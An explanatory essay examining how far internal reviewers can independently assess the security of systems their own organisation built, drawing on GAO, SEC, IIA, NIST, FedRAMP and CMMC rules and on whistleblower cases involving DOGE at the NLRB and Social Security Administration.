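# Can internal review independently assess the security of systems its own organisation built?

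## What independent review means and what a security review must show

Organisations that run computer systems have to judge whether those systems are secure, which means working out who could break in, what an intruder or dishonest employee could steal, and what someone could misuse. When somebody warns that a system is insecure, the organisation that built it is usually the first to investigate. An internal review is an assessment or investigation by people whom that organisation employs or directs. An external review is done by people outside the organisation, regardless of who pays them or how much they are allowed to see. Accountants and government auditors have long worried about how far to trust reviewers who have a stake in what they review, and the companies that build advanced AI models now face the same problem.

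Suppose an engineer at one of those companies reports that too many employees can copy its model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Her managers pass the report to the team that built the access system, the software that controls which employees can open which files, and ask whether she is right.

A wrong answer could do lasting harm, because stolen model weights can't be reset like leaked passwords. A thief with a copy can run the model on other machines for years and hand out further copies, and the company has no way to switch any of them off. User monitoring and account bans work only on the company's own servers, so they don't affect stolen copies. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that model-level safeguards don't protect against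 theft of the weights. Protection has to come from the systems around the model, such as access controls and logging, which are what the engineer is complaining about.

Some of the claims in her report are matters of fact: how many accounts can read the files, whether a person with such an account could get a file that large off the network, whether the logs would show it, and whether anyone has already done it. But "too many" is a judgement, and the access team already judged how many accounts should have access when it set the permissions. Her managers are now asking the team to assess its own decision. This is self-review, which means judging work that one did, designed or approved. Outsiders can also review their own work, for instance when a consulting firm audits a system it designed.

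### Independence in fact and in appearance

A reviewer is independent to the extent that they have no stake in the result, are outside the builders' chain of command, and are free of the builders' control over what the review examines and publishes. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, writes the standards for audits of US government bodies. *Independence*, the chapter of those standards on the subject, distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance. Auditors have independence of mind when no outside influence compromises their professional judgement, and independence in appearance when no circumstances would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that something had compromised it.

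Appearances matter even when an auditor is honest, because other people can generally assess a state of mind only by observing external facts. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gave this reason when it rewrote its rules for the auditors of company accounts in 2000. The access team may be scrupulous, look hard, find nothing wrong and truthfully tell the board so. But a defensive team would send the board the same message, and the board could not tell the two apart.

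The SEC judges an auditor's independence by circumstances. *The Critical Importance of the General Standard of Auditor Independence* (2022), a statement by SEC staff, lists the four that the agency considers first: whether the auditor has a mutual or conflicting interest with the client, audits their own work, acts as the client's manager or employee, or acts as its advocate. The access team fails the first three tests, and fails the fourth if any member defends the design in a meeting. Every in-house reviewer fails the third, because they are employees. By this standard, which investors apply to company accounts, no internal review is independent, so the useful question is how far short a given review falls.

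### Degrees of independence

The engineer's managers could instead send her report to a different engineering team, which has no design of its own to defend. But if both teams answer to the same vice-president, the second team's careers depend on someone whom a bad finding would embarrass. GAO calls this kind of problem a structural threat, and its clearest example is an audit unit within the reporting line of the area it audits. When GAO assesses an audit organisation's independence, it also treats all the offices under common control as one, so an office does not count as independent of a system just because a sister office designed it.

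Internal audit, a step further away, is a unit that checks an organisation's other units and reports to the board instead of to their managers. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's world body, sets out its current rules in the *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024). Under these rules, the board authorises the hiring and removal of the head of internal audit and meets that person without management in the room. The IIA also describes signs that this arrangement is failing: managers narrow the board-approved scope (the systems, dates and questions a reviewer may examine), restrict access to records or staff, press auditors to change their findings, or underfund the unit. The company still pays its internal auditors, and a scandal about stolen weights would hurt them along with everyone else.

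An outside firm does not report to the organisation's managers, but it does have the organisation as a client. GAO counts heavy dependence on one client's fees as a threat to independence, along with the threat of being replaced after a disagreement over a report. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers who give outside assessors access to non-public information usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that the developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper calls for auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and industry. It also calls for an urgent search for ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit.

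The most independent reviewers are bodies with legal powers, which do not need the organisation's consent. GAO describes the protections that make a government audit office structurally independent of the agency it audits. For example, the legislature may appoint the office's head, or the law may stop the agency from abolishing the office or interfering with the scope, timing and content of its reports.

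The people furthest from a system tend to know it least and get the least access to it. Gomez and colleagues observe, however, that deeper access to technical information improves assurance but also increases the risk of a leak. The engineer complains that too many people can reach the weights, and each reviewer who needs to test the access system could add to that number. Gomez and colleagues suggest measures including tiered access, isolated "clean rooms" for handling sensitive material, and permissions that expire after a set time.

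### The three lines and the rule against auditing one's own work

Many companies describe these roles with the three lines model, which the IIA first published in 2013. The first line is the operators who run a system and its safeguards, and who are responsible for the risk. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who advise, monitor and challenge the operators but are still part of management. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board.

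The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) said in its 2020 paper on the Three Lines Model that risk and compliance staff are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. The IIA replaced that paper on July 8, 2026 (IIA, *Statements of Position*). The new version keeps the same core structure, according to an accounting firm's summary, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026).

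Security staff fit the model badly. The 2013 version named security as an example of a second-line function. The 2026 version gives no examples, and Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, asks where information security now belongs. Security staff design and operate safeguards, which is first-line work, but they also supply expertise and challenge to everyone else, which is second-line work. Marks thinks the new definition is so broad that he doubts the model changes any board decision. Even if he is wrong about that, the overlap is a problem for the engineer. In most subjects, a company has specialists who check the operators. For access to the weights, the specialists may well be the operators, and the internal auditors are the first people clearly separate from the system.

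The IIA tells internal auditors not to assess specific activities for which they were previously responsible. If an auditor was responsible for an activity within the previous 12 months, the IIA presumes that the auditor's objectivity is impaired, even without evidence of actual bias. The reason it gives is that people lack a critical perspective on their own work and so overlook its mistakes, which can happen even when they mean well. GAO adds that auditors who discover a significant error in a service their own organisation provided have an interest in how that error is reported.

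The IIA applies the same thinking to the head of internal audit. If that person temporarily runs another function, such as compliance, an independent third party must provide assurance for that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards. The IIA also warns about audits of any activity overseen by the executive to whom the audit head reports administratively. An audit head who reported administratively to the chief security officer would face this problem when auditing weight access.

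The twelve-month period is a convention, and the IIA says that doubts may last longer. The rule also applies only to people who provide internal audit services. A company can still send the engineer's complaint to the access team, as long as it doesn't call the team's answer an audit. Often it should send the complaint there, because the team knows where the permissions are and may be able to fix a flaw the same day.

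### Why security is harder to certify than accounts

Most thinking about independent review comes from financial auditing, and only part of it applies to security. A financial auditor gives an opinion on a period that has ended, can confirm balances with the bank, and can estimate the error rate across all invoices from a sample. A security reviewer has no ledger to reconcile, though the difference is one of degree, since fraudsters also hide things from auditors. One working example is enough to show that a system has a flaw, but to show that it has none, the reviewer would have to cover every account, every piece of software, every way of combining them, and every technique that attackers know or will later invent. Sampling does not solve this problem, because a thief needs only one account with the wrong restrictions, even if 999 others have the right ones.

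Reviewers therefore tend to test the narrower question of whether the organisation has sensible safeguards and follows them. The IIA's *Cybersecurity Topical Requirement* (2025), which took effect on February 5, 2026, provides a baseline for this. It covers the design and implementation of an organisation's governance, risk management and control processes for cybersecurity. An organisation can do well on all of these and still have an exploitable vulnerability, because good processes make a break-in less likely but don't rule it out.

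Two clean reports with identical wording can justify different levels of confidence, depending on how likely each reviewer was to detect and report a flaw. Let *p* be the probability, before the review, that the access system has a serious flaw, and let *d* be the probability that the reviewer would detect and report such a flaw if it existed. Assuming the reviewer never reports a flaw that isn't there, the probability that the flaw exists despite a clean report is *p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*). If *p* is 50%, a clean report lowers the probability of a flaw to about 17% when *d* is 80%, but only to about 38% when *d* is 40%.

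An internal review that reports a flaw is much easier to trust than one that reports none. Suppose the access team writes back that the engineer is right and several hundred accounts can read the files. Anyone with permission can check this by counting the accounts, and the team had good reason to hope for a different answer.

Even a security review that correctly finds no problems soon becomes outdated. Software changes, staff change jobs and keep their old permissions, and attackers who meet one barrier try another. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses when an assumption fails. Gomez and colleagues expect tests of a model's behaviour to become outdated fastest, because people keep finding new ways to get around its refusals.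 Findings about access controls and logging should last longer, and findings about who has authority over what should last longest.

A security review can reasonably show only that, on a given date and for the systems and tests it covered, certain people could copy the weights and the reviewer found no way for others to do so. It should also state what the reviewer took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits, based on how much the auditor relies on the company's own account. Only at the top level could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they judged the upper two levels not yet feasible, so for now even a good outside audit of an AI developer relies partly on what the developer says.

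*d* depends on several things that can go wrong separately. A reviewer who has a 90% chance of each of seeing the relevant evidence, spotting the flaw in it, and getting the finding into the report will succeed only about 73% of the time. Outsiders have to guess at *d* from what they know about the reviewer. These points give four questions to ask of any security review, internal or external.

1. Can the reviewer see the evidence? The access team can open every log and permission list. An outside firm sees what its contract allows.
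2. Can the reviewer find the flaw? This takes skill and time, and also a willingness to doubt the design, which is hardest for the people who drew it up.
3. Can the reviewer report it freely? Somebody may have the power to narrow the question, soften the wording, hold the report back or end the reviewer's career.
4. Will outsiders believe the result? The engineer, the board, customers and regulators were not in the room, and they have to judge the answer largely by who gave it.

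## How federal rules decide who may assess a system

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the security standards that most federal agencies follow. Agencies assess their own systems under those standards, and inspectors general check the agencies' work once a year. Separate programmes cover the cloud services that agencies rent and the contractors that hold military information.

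### One system from design to operation

Suppose an agency builds a system that will process disability benefit claims and hold medical records and bank details. Before anyone uses the system, the agency follows the steps in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). In the first step, which is preparatory, senior officials assign the roles. One official, the system owner, gets the system built and keeps it running. A senior manager, the authorizing official, accepts the system's risk and permits it to operate. NIST forbids one person from holding both roles for the same system.

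The owner first categorises the system by judging how much harm would follow if someone read, altered or blocked access to its information. The owner rates each of these three harms as low, moderate or high, and the highest rating applies to the whole system. The authorizing official reviews and approves the result. The rating later determines whether the agency needs an independent assessor.

The owner then selects security controls, the technical and procedural safeguards that an assessor can test. NIST publishes a starting list for each rating. The owner can add or remove controls to suit the system, and the authorizing official approves the final set. Engineers implement the controls and record where the result differs from the plan. Some controls come from elsewhere in the agency. For example, the benefits system might use a login service that every office shares, and the team that runs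 the service is responsible for its security.

An assessor then checks whether the controls are in place, work as intended and produce the desired result. The authorizing official, or a deputy, selects the assessor and approves the test plan. The assessor's report goes to the authorizing official. NIST allows an owner who disagrees with a finding to write a rebuttal in an addendum, but the addendum can't change what the assessor wrote. The owner may also decide that a finding is inconsequential, but it stays in the report.

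The authorizing official reads the report and the owner's plan for fixing the remaining problems, then decides whether to let the system run. A deputy can do almost all of this, but only the authorizing official can accept the risk. Once the system is running, the owner monitors it, reassesses controls on a schedule and sends status reports to the authorizing official, who decides whether the risk is still acceptable.

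NIST doesn't prescribe a single reporting line for assessors. In agencies that manage assessments centrally, they may work for the senior agency information security officer, whom the chief information officer appoints. According to NIST's *RMF Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2024), that officer can also advise on whether a system's risk is acceptable, help the owner assemble the file that goes to the authorizing official, and serve as the authorizing official's deputy. One person could therefore manage the assessors, help the owner make the case for approval, and prepare the decision.

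### What counts as an independent assessor

Control CA-2(1), in Revision 5 of NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, requires organisations to "employ independent assessors or assessment teams to conduct control assessments." The accompanying discussion explains independence with the same four tests that the SEC applies to company auditors. Among other things, assessors may not assess their own work or act as managers or employees of the organisation they assess.

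NIST says that independent assessments can come from "elements within organizations", although its test about employees, read literally, would rule out every in-house assessor. The two statements are consistent only if "organisation" in the four tests means the office that owns the system, not the whole agency. On that reading, someone from the agency's central security office may assess the benefits system, provided they had no part in developing, operating or managing it. This standard is looser than GAO's for audit organisations, which treats offices under common control as one.

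The authorizing official decides how much independence is enough, based on the system's rating and the risk. NIST tells the official to consult the inspector general, the chief information officer and the heads of security and privacy first. Even if an outside firm is hired, the official should ask whether the system owner was directly involved in the contract or could influence the firm in some other way. NIST makes an exception for small organisations, and for those whose structure forces them to use assessors from the system owner's chain of command. They can achieve independence by having a separate team of experts carefully review the results.

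NIST's baselines require independent assessors for moderate- and high-impact systems under CA-2(1), and NIST repeats this in its FAQ on the assessment step. An agency may assess a low-impact system itself. According to the *Crosswalk*, the assessor can be the system's own security officer, who helped the owner choose the controls. NIST accepts this self-review because a failure would do limited harm.

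A companion control, CA-7(1), applies the same four tests to the monitoring that continues after approval. It also belongs to the moderate and high baselines, but the degree of independence it requires depends on the agency's monitoring strategy. An agency can set a stricter rule than NIST's. Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises US space programmes, offers a model requirement that assessors come from outside the operational chain of command and have had no role in developing, implementing or operating the system.

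Even when CA-2(1) applies, the assessor's report can rely partly on the builders' own judgement. If the developer has tested a control, the assessor may sometimes use those results. Shared controls are assessed separately, and the team that supplies them may choose the assessor. The people testing the benefits system might therefore rely on an assessment of the login service by someone the login team chose. NIST's documents also differ over who chooses the assessor for the system itself. The framework gives the authorizing official primary responsibility, while the *Crosswalk* lists selecting assessors among the duties of information owners or system owners.

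### How an assessor tests a control

NIST's manual for assessors, SP 800-53A Revision 5, gives them three methods: examine, interview and test. To check that an agency disables the accounts of people who leave, for example, an assessor can examine the written procedure and compare the list of active accounts with the personnel list. The assessor can also interview administrators about what they do on someone's last day, and test the control by trying to log in with a former employee's account. For each point in the assessment procedure, the assessor records a finding of "satisfied" or "other than satisfied".

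These methods depend on the builders to different degrees. Assessors who read procedures and interview staff rely on what the staff have written down or are willing to say, while assessors who try to log in produce their own evidence. The manual also lets an agency set the depth and coverage of the work at basic, focused or comprehensive. An outsider's basic assessment could miss a flaw that a comprehensive one by a colleague of the builders would find. The authorizing official also approves these choices as part of the test plan.

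### The inspector general's yearly evaluation

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) adds a check that the authorizing official doesn't control. Each year, an agency's inspector general, or an outside auditor whom the inspector general chooses, must evaluate the agency's security programme and test a selection of its systems. Inspectors general work inside their agencies, but the law protects their audits, and they report to Congress as well as to the agency head. However, a president can remove many of them, and President Trump removed more than a dozen in January 2025.

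The evaluators rate security on a five-level maturity scale. At level 1, "ad hoc", staff deal with problems as they come up. At level 2, "defined", the agency has written policies but doesn't apply them consistently. At level 3, "consistently implemented", it does, and at level 4, "managed and measurable", it also uses data to check how well they work. Level 5 is "optimized". The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues the instructions, generally treats level 4 as the threshold for an effective programme.

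For fiscal year 2026, OMB chose 20 core and 5 supplemental metrics, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026). The metrics came from the previous year's guidance, OMB's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025). OMB developed them with the inspectors general's own council, CIGIE, which was itself audited against the same 25 metrics between March and June 2026. OMB also took feedback from others, including representatives of the government's information and security chiefs, so the people whose programmes are rated had some say in the metrics.

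Inspectors general do give their own agencies poor marks for security. OPM OIG (2025) rated the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which manages the federal civil service, at level 2 for fiscal year 2025. HUD OIG rated the Department of Housing and Urban Development at level 3 that year. Both ratings fell short of the usual threshold.

These ratings describe an agency's whole security programme, so they reveal little about any one system. OPM's overall score comes from weighted averages across ten areas, which can hide a serious weakness in one of them. The evaluations can also be slow. The Defense Department's inspector general announced a review in December 2024 and published an advisory, *The DoW's FY 2025 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (DoW OIG, 2026), in July 2026. (The department now also calls itself the Department of War, or DoW.) The advisory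 came with a warning that its results did not fully represent the department's overall rating. The yearly evaluation might catch a flaw in the benefits system, but only if the inspector general happened to choose that system and test the right control.

### Cloud services and the assessors their providers pay

When an agency rents a cloud service, a company outside the government has built it. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) certifies such services so that many agencies can rely on the same assessment. The cloud provider hires and pays the assessor. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* explains that this lets the supply of assessors grow with demand and spares taxpayers the cost of the initial assessment. The arrangement also gives assessors the kind of financial interest that GAO warns about, since a provider that dislikes one firm's work can hire another.

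FedRAMP tries to limit conflicts of interest by controlling who can be an assessor. Under rules issued in June (FedRAMP, 2026), each firm needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, which checks it every year and reassesses it fully every two years. A firm that has advised a provider on a service can't assess that service for two years, twice as long as the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) makes internal auditors wait. Assessments must be "not influenced by provider demands". A firm that loses FedRAMP's recognition twice can never get it back.

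Another of these rules may make assessors less independent. An assessor must complete at least two assessments every two years to keep its recognition. This removes firms that never do the work, but it also means assessors must keep finding providers willing to hire them.

FedRAMP is also replacing its Rev5 certification process with 20x. Rev5 relied on long written accounts of how a provider meets each NIST control. Under 20x, providers supply measurements of security outcomes, called Key Security Indicators, and automate much of the checking. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced in June that 20x was no longer a pilot. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the new rules also replaced the low, moderate and high levels with Classes B, C and D, and added an entry-level Class A.

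FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) makes independent assessment optional for Class A and compulsory every year for the other classes. Assessors must check both that a safeguard exists and that it works. If a provider says its firewall blocks certain traffic, for example, the assessor needs evidence of the firewall's settings and evidence that it blocks the traffic. Assessors can't rely on documents and screenshots alone, and should read the underlying code where appropriate. A 20x assessment must cover every indicator each year, while Rev5 providers can spread the assessment of some controls over three years.

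Assessors now have a smaller part in the final decision. When FedRAMP itself decides on a certification, they no longer write a separate report or recommend whether to certify, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. They give their findings to the provider, which includes them in its own security record. The provider may reformat the findings but not change their meaning, and the assessor must check that the meaning is unchanged. FedRAMP also expects the assessor to take part in its review and explain any concerns. When an agency sponsors a Rev5 certification, the agency's authorizing official can still ask for a traditional report and usually relies on the assessor for a recommendation.

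FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* traces this shift to a change in the law. The programme's founding memo in 2011 called for third-party assessors, but Congress later made FedRAMP itself responsible for the assessment and allowed outside assessors to help. The change probably makes the decision more independent, because FedRAMP no longer relies on a recommendation from a firm that the provider pays. However, it still depends on that firm for much of the evidence.

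Assessors may also give providers advice during an assessment. They can suggest better ways to test or report, but they can't tell a provider that a particular design will pass. FedRAMP says they must keep enough distance to challenge the provider's claims. That distance could be hard to keep in practice, since a firm that suggests an improvement may soon be judging it.

Few services had completed the new process by early November 2026. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* reported seven Class A certifications and one full Class C, which went to the AI search company Perplexity. Nearly 100 products had started the process. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reported that 26 companies had received limited certifications during the earlier pilot, including one for Perplexity's product. FedRAMP will stop accepting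 new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, but existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028.

### Military contractors and the price of a self-assessment

The Defense Department's contractors keep sensitive but unclassified information, such as drawings of weapon parts, on their own networks. In November 2020 the department began requiring many of them to score themselves against the 110 security requirements in another NIST standard, SP 800-171. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it hasn't met, so scores can be as low as −203.

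The department also attached a confidence level to each score. A contractor's self-assessment earned only "low" confidence because, the department said, the contractor had generated the score itself. For "medium" confidence, government staff had to review the self-assessment, study the contractor's documents and question its staff. For "high" confidence, they also had to verify the safeguards, for instance by watching the contractor demonstrate them. A perfect score of 110 could therefore carry any of the three levels. The caution was reasonable, as some contractors' self-scores later proved false.

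The newer Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme goes further and makes the choice of assessor depend on what the contractor holds.

| CMMC level | Information at stake | Requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic contract information | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2, self-assessed | Some controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor, every three years |
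| 2, certified | More sensitive controlled information | 110 | An accredited private firm, every three years |
| 3 | Information that the most capable attackers are likely to seek | The same 110, plus 24 more | Government assessors, every three years |

At every level, a senior company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies, and a false statement can bring legal liability. The contractor hires and pays the accredited firm, as cloud providers do under FedRAMP. At Level 3 the assessors are government employees, so the contractor can't replace them if it dislikes the result.

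The department's contract rule introduced the programme gradually, starting with self-assessments on November 10, 2025. It scheduled certification by accredited firms for November 10, 2026, Level 3 assessments for November 10, 2027, and full use of the programme for November 10, 2028. Even then, the contractors with the least sensitive information will continue to assess themselves, partly because sending outside assessors to tens of thousands of companies would be slow and expensive.

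### The manager who sets the assessor's distance

All these rules are based on the idea that an organisation can usefully assess its own systems if it separates the assessors from the builders, and that the results deserve less confidence when there is less separation. The Defense Department's labels are the clearest example. NIST follows the same idea by requiring more independence as the possible harm grows, but it doesn't require a confidence label on the result. So if one clean assessment came from the system's own security officer and another from an outside team, the authorizing official has to remember which is which.

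The authorizing official's position is the weak point in NIST's arrangement. NIST expects this person to oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the work it supports. For the benefits system, this could be the head of the benefits programme, who has told Congress that claims will move online by the spring. She sets how independent the assessor must be, approves the test plan, and decides which findings need immediate action. A more independent assessor or a longer test could delay her launch.

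It makes sense for her to decide whether to accept the risk, because every system carries some and somebody has to weigh it against the harm of leaving claimants with paper forms. An assessor who answers only for security would have little reason to accept any. She is also accountable if the system fails, so she has reason to want bad news early. But she doesn't need to choose how independent the assessor is. An agency could leave the decision about risk with her and let someone with no stake in the launch date choose the assessor.

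NIST offers a partial remedy in two controls that require several authorizing officials to approve a system together. The stronger one requires at least one official from another organisation. NIST says that joint authorisation makes the decision more independent, but it doesn't include either control in its baselines, even for high-impact systems. An agency has to choose to add one, and the authorizing official approves the list of controls.

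## How security disclosures are investigated in government and companies

The assessments that NIST requires follow a schedule. When an employee warns outside that schedule that a system is insecure, other laws determine who investigates. The main federal procedure assigns the investigation to the head of the agency that the employee is complaining about.

### A disclosure to the Special Counsel

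Suppose that a year after the disability benefits system goes live, one of its administrators discovers that contractors can copy medical records without leaving a trace in the logs. Her manager promises to look into it, but nothing changes. She can then go to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), a small federal agency that handles whistleblowers' complaints and is unrelated to the special prosecutors of the same name. Section 1213 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, *Provisions relating to disclosures of violations of law, gross mismanagement* (2023), sets out the procedure.

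An agency employee who wants to report poor security must first fit her warning into one of the categories in whistleblower law, which doesn't list poor security itself. She must reasonably believe that her information shows a violation of a law, rule or regulation; gross mismanagement; a gross waste of funds; an abuse of authority; or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Missing logs probably break one of the agency's security rules, so they would fit the first category. A new kind of attack that no rule covers would be harder to place.

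OSC has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that she has disclosed wrongdoing of this kind. If so, it must send the information to the agency head, who must investigate and report back within 60 days, or longer if OSC agrees in writing. The agency head signs the report, which must describe how the agency investigated, summarise the evidence, list any apparent violations and state what the agency has done or plans to do. Only the agency's current staff, former staff and job applicants, or federal employees who learned of the problem through their work, can trigger this duty. If an engineer at the contractor that built the system gives the same warning, OSC may forward it, but the agency only has to explain what action it is taking and when it will finish.

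Section 1213 lets the agency head choose who runs the investigation. That could be the inspector general, a team from another office, or the chief information officer whose staff run the system. The section has no rule like NIST's that assessors may not assess their own work.

The administrator gets the report and has 15 days to comment on it. This is a useful check because she knows the system and might notice that the investigators looked at the wrong server. But if the agency finds evidence of a crime and refers it to the Attorney General, she doesn't get the report, so she can't comment in some of the most serious cases.

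OSC then decides whether the agency's findings "appear reasonable". It can ask for a supplemental report, and it sends the agency's report, the administrator's comments and its own comments to the president and the congressional committees that oversee the agency. But OSC reviews the report, and section 1213 gives it no power to examine the logs. If the agency missed the flaw and wrote a coherent report, OSC would have little besides the administrator's comments to suggest a problem.

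Cases that go through OSC sometimes end in public criticism of an agency. Newhouse (2026) reported one such case in August, about the AbilityOne programme, in *Federal disability employment program faced widespread compliance problems, whistleblower investigation finds*. The commission that runs the programme responded that many of the problems dated from periods of disruption such as the pandemic.

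### Inspectors general, Congress and classified information

The administrator could go to her agency's inspector general instead. The inspector general's own staff would investigate, and they would have a legal right to the agency's records. The managers of the benefits system would have no say in choosing the investigators. But the inspector general can decline to open a case, and faces no 60-day deadline after opening one.

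She could also write to Congress, since federal law protects her right to do so. A committee chair can usually demand documents by subpoena, but members of the minority party generally can't, so they often ask GAO to audit the agency.

A recent audit shows how an agency can obstruct this route. Democratic members of Congress asked GAO to examine what staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, could access in six agencies' computer systems. After 18 months, GAO published *Congress and the Public Lack Assurance That Systems and Data Were Protected* (GAO, 2026) in September. According to FedScoop's *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (2026), two of the six agencies never answered GAO's requests for information about access. A third, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, argued that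 GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's senior minority member, which GAO disputes. Two others, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the SEC, told GAO that they had found no security or privacy incidents involving DOGE staff. MeriTalk's *GAO* reported that GAO couldn't verify this because neither agency gave it access to the systems that track incidents and user activity.

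GAO also examined DOGE's access to the government's payment systems at the Treasury. FedScoop's *DOGE duo ducked security rules during Treasury stint, GAO finds* reports that a DOGE employee sent an unencrypted file containing 350 people's personal information outside the department. Officials said they had discussed it with their privacy office and considered the disclosure "low risk". GAO asked for proof that the privacy office had agreed, but the officials had none.

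Classified information needs separate handling. OSC warns employees not to put any on its disclosure form, *Report Government Wrongdoing (Disclosure)*. If a disclosure involves foreign intelligence or counterintelligence that the law or an executive order keeps secret, section 1213 requires OSC to send it to the National Security Advisor and the two congressional intelligence committees. Under a 1998 law, intelligence agency staff take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency head then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. An employee who wants to approach the committees directly must first tell the agency head, through the inspector general, and follow the head's instructions for doing so securely.

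### Daniel Berulis at the National Labor Relations Board

In April 2025 Daniel Berulis, who worked in IT at the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), sent a disclosure to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) and the Senate Intelligence Committee. The NLRB handles disputes between employers and unions, and its files include confidential evidence from both. In a sworn declaration, part of Whistleblower Aid's *Disclosure of Cyber Security Breach and Data Exfiltration through DOGE Systems* (2025), Berulis said that after DOGE staff arrived in early March, about 10 gigabytes of data appeared to have left the case management system. He also said that logs for the period were missing and that someone had switched off monitoring tools.

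Berulis's managers took him seriously. By his account, the chief information officer reviewed the evidence and concluded that case data was probably involved. He then set up a group of about ten people that met weekly, closed an opening to the public internet and moved money into better monitoring. The group also admitted that it probably couldn't reconstruct what had happened. In late March, the official in charge of security decided that the incident met the criteria for a report to US-CERT, the federal team that helps agencies investigate intrusions. Berulis says instructions to drop the report and the investigation came on April 3 or 4, but he doesn't say who gave them.

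If his account is right, the internal review failed at the reporting stage. The technical staff had looked hard, realised they lacked the evidence to settle the matter, and asked for outside help, but someone above them refused the request.

Berulis was careful not to claim more than he could prove. His lawyers' covering letter refers to "near real-time access by users in Russia", but his declaration describes more than 20 login attempts from a Russian address, which the NLRB's rule against foreign logins blocked. He also says the missing logs make it impossible to prove exactly what data left, and asks for an investigation. NPR's *A whistleblower's disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025) reports that 11 technical experts reviewed his account. They could judge whether his reading of the evidence was sensible, but they couldn't supply the missing logs.

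The NLRB said it had already investigated and found no breach, according to FedScoop's *National Labor Relations Board watchdog investigating DOGE, potential data breach*. The article also confirmed that the agency's inspector general had opened a separate inquiry.

A year later GAO published *National Labor Relations Board Detailees Did Not Access IT Systems* (GAO, 2026), which found that two DOGE staff assigned to the agency on April 16, 2025 never collected their laptops or signed in. The report covers only April 16 to July 25, 2025, so despite its title it doesn't clear DOGE of Berulis's allegations, which are about March. GAO left the earlier period to the inspector general to avoid duplicating that inquiry. NLRB officials also told GAO that DOGE first contacted them on April 15, the day after Berulis sent his disclosure. This contradicts his account of a visit in March, but GAO didn't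 test the officials' statement.

The NLRB had deleted some of the DOGE staff's accounts before GAO asked to see the systems. According to GAO's notes, the deletions stopped it from checking what the accounts had permission to do, but it could still read the sign-in logs for the main accounts, which the staff would have needed to reach anything else. The notes support a narrower conclusion than the *Wired* article excerpted in beSpacific's *Federal Investigators Say Certain DOGE Records Were Deleted* (2026), which treats the deletions as the loss of the records that would show what DOGE did.

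The inspector general's inquiry was still open in mid-July 2026, 15 months after the disclosure. Three bodies had looked at the matter by then, but the only published finding from an outsider covered months other than the ones in question.

### Charles Borges at the Social Security Administration

In August 2025, Charles Borges, then chief data officer of the Social Security Administration (SSA), alleged that DOGE staff had put a live copy of the agency's master file, NUMIDENT, in a cloud environment. The file holds the details people give when they apply for a Social Security card, including their parents' names. Borges made the allegation in Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), which went to the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) and four congressional committees. According to the disclosure, the copy apparently had no independent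 security oversight and no record of who had opened it. Borges had learned of this from reports by others.

He had already raised the problem with officials in the chief information officer's office and had heard of no remedy. By his account, the chief information officer had authorised the copy, so the officials he warned would have had to judge their own chief's decision.

Borges resigned within days of the disclosure. He described exclusion, isolation and "a culture of fear" in his resignation letter, quoted in FIPA's *Social Security whistleblower who claims DOGE mishandled Americans' sensitive data resigns*.

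The first official confirmation of any of his concerns came in a lawsuit that unions had brought to limit DOGE's access to Social Security data. On January 16, 2026, the Justice Department corrected statements the government had made to the court. The Associated Press' *Social Security watchdog opens probe into alleged misuse of data* (2026) reports the government's admissions that DOGE staff had unauthorised access to sensitive data, shared data through an unapproved outside service, and signed a "voter data agreement" with a political advocacy group. The Social Security Administration didn't know what data was on the outside service or whether it was still there.

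Those admissions don't settle his most serious allegation. Borges, who was by then running for office, told PBS News Hour in *Whistleblower responds after DOJ says DOGE mishandled data* (2026) that the filing supported two of his three claims, but that nobody had yet proved or refuted the one about the cloud copy. He argued that an agency that had protected the data could easily produce the paperwork to show it. That is a fair point, and SSA's failure to produce any counts against the agency, but it isn't evidence that anybody stole the data. If the copy had no access records, as Borges alleges, SSA couldn't prove that nobody had opened it, even if that were true.

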